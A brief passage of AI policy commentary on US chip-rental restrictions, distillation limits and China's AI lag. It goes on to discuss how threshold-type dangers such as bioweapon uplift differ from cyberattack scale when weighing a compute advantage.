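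The United States has recently tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American developers have made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the two measures together could increase the Chinese lag to about nine months, from three to six. Even if this projection proves correct, it won't show how much the chip rules achieved on their own.

For dangerous capabilities, the right score depends on the harm. If the danger lies in crossing a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a key step in making a biological weapon, further progress by the leading model does not stop others from crossing it later. The number of computer systems an attacker can break into at once has no such threshold, so a lasting advantage in compute could still matter for that harm. A target's safety also depends on how fast its defenders improve.
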